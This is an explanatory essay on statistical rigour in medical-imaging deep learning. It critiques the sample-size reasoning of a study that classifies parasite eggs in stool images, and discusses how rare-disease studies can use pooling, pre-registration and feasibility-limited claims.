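In *Constructing a Predictive Model for STH and Schistosomiasis Classification From Microscopic Images*, Belachew, Calpotura and colleagues (2025) justified their sample size with calculations, which is unusual. They trained models to recognise the eggs of parasitic worms in microscope pictures of stool. Their 1,490 images came from 285 slides and fell into five classes of about 300 images each, four for types of parasite and one for negative samples. Their best model used frozen features from a pretrained VGG16 network, and they report that it was 99.35% accurate.

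They made two calculations:

1. About 76 images per group are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 95%, with an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real.
2. About 249 images are enough to measure an accuracy of 99.35% to within ±1 point.

Since each class had about 300 images, they concluded that they had enough.

The arithmetic is correct, and Belachew and colleagues get several other things right. They count slides as well as images, acknowledge that several images from one slide are worth less than the same number from different slides, and state that they split the data by slide. They also write that the models need testing on independent slides.

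The study's main mistake is to compare these requirements with the whole dataset, because both calculations apply to test images. The study used 10% of its images for testing, or about 149 images and 30 per class. This is well below its own figure of 249. Even if a model recognised all 30 images of one parasite, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 89% to 100%.

Their calculations also treat the images as independent, but there were about five per slide. If results from the same slide had a correlation of 0.5, the 149 test images would measure accuracy only as precisely as 48 independent ones. That would be fewer than even the first calculation requires, although testing both models on the same images would help somewhat. The laboratories also examined duplicate smears, so two slides may have come from the same person, and the paper doesn't give the number of people.

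The second calculation is also flawed because it starts from the accuracy they had already observed. Measuring a very high accuracy takes few test images because nearly all the answers are correct. When they trained VGG16 as a classifier on its own, it was only 80% accurate, and measuring that to within ±1 point would take about 6,100 images. A team planning a study doesn't know what accuracy it will get, so it should calculate the sample size from a cautious guess.

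Neither calculation concerns the training data. Belachew and colleagues argue that transfer learning and augmentation reduced the number of images they needed. This is plausible, but they could have tested it with a learning curve.

The results are also odd. With 149 test images, each answer changes the accuracy by 0.67 points, so a single test could give 99.33% or 100%, but not the reported 99.35%, or the 99.26%, 99.29% and 99.31% reported for other models. These could be averages over several tests, or the test set could have included altered copies of images. The paper puts augmentation before the split in one passage and after it in another. If it came before, data may have leaked between the training and test sets. Readers can't tell what happened, because the main text gives neither confidence intervals nor the promised results per slide.

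A better justification would have started from the number of slides. If a model recognises 95% of the slides with a given parasite, measuring this to within 5 points takes 73 independent test slides, and no class had more than 67 in total. Five-fold cross-validation by slide would have used all 285 slides for testing. At 95% accuracy, that gives an overall margin of about ±2.5 points, or somewhat more because the training sets overlap. The team could then have reported the overall accuracy with some confidence and called the results for each parasite preliminary.

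### Research on rare diseases

A team studying a rare disease with 40 patients can still report everything in the longer results paragraph, and most of it requires no additional data. Journals would put an end to such work if they insisted on narrow intervals.

The sample size is easy to justify. *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease*, a review of networks that outline malformed hearts, found that none of the studies it covered explained how the researchers chose their sample size. "We included every eligible patient our hospital treated in ten years" would be a good explanation, as long as the team also states how precise a result it can expect from that number of patients.

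The objection has some force, because reviewers may reject a paper for its wide interval and accept a similar one that gives no interval. Researchers would then learn to leave intervals out. Reviewers who want better reporting have to accept papers with wide intervals if the papers' claims are modest enough.

Pooling data is the most effective way to get narrower confidence intervals. Suppose five hospitals each have 40 patients. If one hospital tests a model on 10 of its patients and the model classifies all 10 correctly, the interval for its accuracy is 72% to 100%. If the hospitals combine their data, they can train on data from four hospitals and test on the fifth, then repeat this until each has been the test hospital. With 180 of the 200 patients classified correctly, the interval would be roughly 85% to 93%, ignoring differences between hospitals and the overlap between training sets.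 The five hospitals' results would also give a first idea of how well the method works at a new hospital.

Pooling can introduce a new bias, however. The FDA warns that models may learn misleading patterns when different groups of patients come from different sites. If one hospital supplies most of the diseased patients and another most of the healthy ones, a network can score well by recognising each hospital's scanner rather than the disease. Each hospital should contribute both kinds of patient where possible. When privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing images, a team may be able to send its finished network to another hospital for testing.

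**Pre-registration** means publishing the plan before analysing the data, including the main score, the threshold, the split and the comparison model. This makes it much harder to try fifty pipelines and report only the best, although it doesn't narrow the interval. Registration also leaves a public record of studies whose results never appear. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to say where readers can find the protocol and registration, or to state that there are none. Registration is less convincing if the team has already explored the same 40 patients, so the team should state in the plan what it has seen.

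**Limiting the claim to feasibility** is often the right choice when neither more patients nor outside data are available. Tejani and colleagues include feasibility among the study goals that researchers can declare. Suppose half of 20 test patients have a rare disease, and a network classifies 17 of the 20 correctly. Guessing would do this well only about once in 800 tries, so the images very probably contain a usable sign of the disease. But the confidence interval for the network's accuracy runs from 64% to 95%. The team can reasonably argue that other hospitals should collect more cases, but it has no basis for recommending the network to doctors.
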